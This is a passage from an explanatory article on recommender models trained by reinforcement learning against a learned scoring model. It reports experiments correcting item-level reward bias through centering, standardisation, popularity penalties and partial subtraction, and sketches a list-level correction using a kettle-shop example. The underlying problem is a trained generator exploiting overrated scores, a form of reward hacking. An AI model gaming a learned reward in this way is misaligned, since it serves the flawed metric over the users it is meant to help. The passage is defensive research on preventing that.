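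| Beauty, code sequences | 1,317; 8.51% | 837; 8.43% | 1,377; 8.52% | 1,830; 8.13% | 1,915; 8.18% |
| Sports, code sequences | 840; 4.73% | 169; 4.18% | 349; 4.47% | 699; 4.33% | 1,652; 4.64% |
| Beauty, single tokens | 857; 8.99% | 544; 8.88% | 729; 9.02% | 829; 9.04% | 874; 9.03% |
| Sports, single tokens | 463; 4.87% | 168; 4.96% | 214; 5.04% | 266; 5.06% | 366; 5.13% |

Standardisation produced the most variety in all four settings, followed by centering, but the size of the effect differed greatly. On the sports data with code sequences, standardisation raised the count almost tenfold, to about twice its level before reinforcement learning. With single tokens, it only doubled the count, which remained below its level before reinforcement learning.

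Accuracy usually improved as well, but on the beauty data with code sequences, centering lowered the hit rate by 0.3 percentage points, a fall that was statistically significant in each of three runs. Gains and losses also depended on how popular the shopper's next purchase was. For shoppers who next bought a product of medium popularity, standardisation raised the hit rate to between 1.3 and 2.8 times its level under the uncorrected reward. For beauty shoppers who next bought a very popular product, it lowered the hit rate from 15.6% to 14.2%.

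The loss is understandable because an item's average score reflects real quality as well as error. Suppose an excellent thermometer scores 9 with every customer, and a dull mug scores 3 with tea drinkers and 1 with everyone else. After centering, the thermometer scores 0 for everyone and the mug scores +1 for tea drinkers, so the generator would recommend the mug to them.

The popularity penalty avoided this loss on the beauty data with code sequences. It restored all the lost variety at a hit rate of 8.52%, arguably a better result than either correction achieved there. It restored much less variety on the sports data. One reason may be that popularity explains only part of the average scores, so a penalty based on it misses products that the scoring model overrates for other reasons. Li and colleagues tried only two penalty strengths, and the stronger one produced more variety in every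 setting, so a still stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

Subtracting only part of the average is another compromise. With half of it subtracted, the beauty model ranked 1,349 different products first and had a hit rate of 8.50%, the same as before reinforcement learning. Centering only the 10% of products with the highest averages achieved 63% to 77% of the increase in variety from centering them all. Estimating the averages from 500 histories gave nearly the same result as using 4,000.

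Rewarding the model for naming the shopper's real next purchase gave a higher hit rate than either corrected reward in three of the four settings, including 8.76% on the beauty data and 4.95% on the sports data with code sequences. Those two runs used a higher learning rate, so the comparison is not exact. The result still suggests that a team with reliable recorded outcomes should try using them as the reward before repairing a learned score.

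### What a list-level version would need

Li and colleagues corrected scores for single products, but their formula would need changes to work for whole lists. A product's average score across users is easy to calculate. But each request has its own candidates, so a particular page of ten products seldom suits more than one request, and averaging that page's score over thousands of users would mean little.

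A team could instead estimate each product's average effect on a page. On past requests where the product was a candidate, it would score a page with the product and the same page with an ordinary product in its place, then average the differences. The corrected reward would be the page's score minus the average effects of the products on it. For 10,000 products and 500 requests each, this takes ten million evaluator calls, or about a minute and a half at the speed reported for the content feed. Rare products might not have 500 suitable requests, and a product's effect may depend on its position, in which case estimating it at each position would multiply the number of calls.

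In the kettle shop, List A has no expensive kettle, List B has one and List C has nine. Suppose an expensive kettle raises an ordinary page's score by 2 on average, and the other products don't change it on average.

| | Score | After subtracting the full average effects | After subtracting half | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List B | 12 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| List C | 15 | −3 | 6 | 6 |

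The full correction removes the incentive to produce List C, but it also removes the reward for List B's real benefit. Subtracting half the correction rightly puts List B first in this example, but with other numbers it could put the wrong list first.

Correcting for products would not be enough if the generator had learned a page template. The average effect of any single product would look normal, so the team would also have to estimate the average effects of arrangements. Those averages would again mix evaluator error with real benefit, since a good arrangement may work for almost everyone. To separate the two, the team could show users some randomly altered pages and measure the effect of each product or arrangement. It could then subtract only the difference between the evaluator's estimate and the measured effect, so that the reward still included the benefit confirmed by the test.
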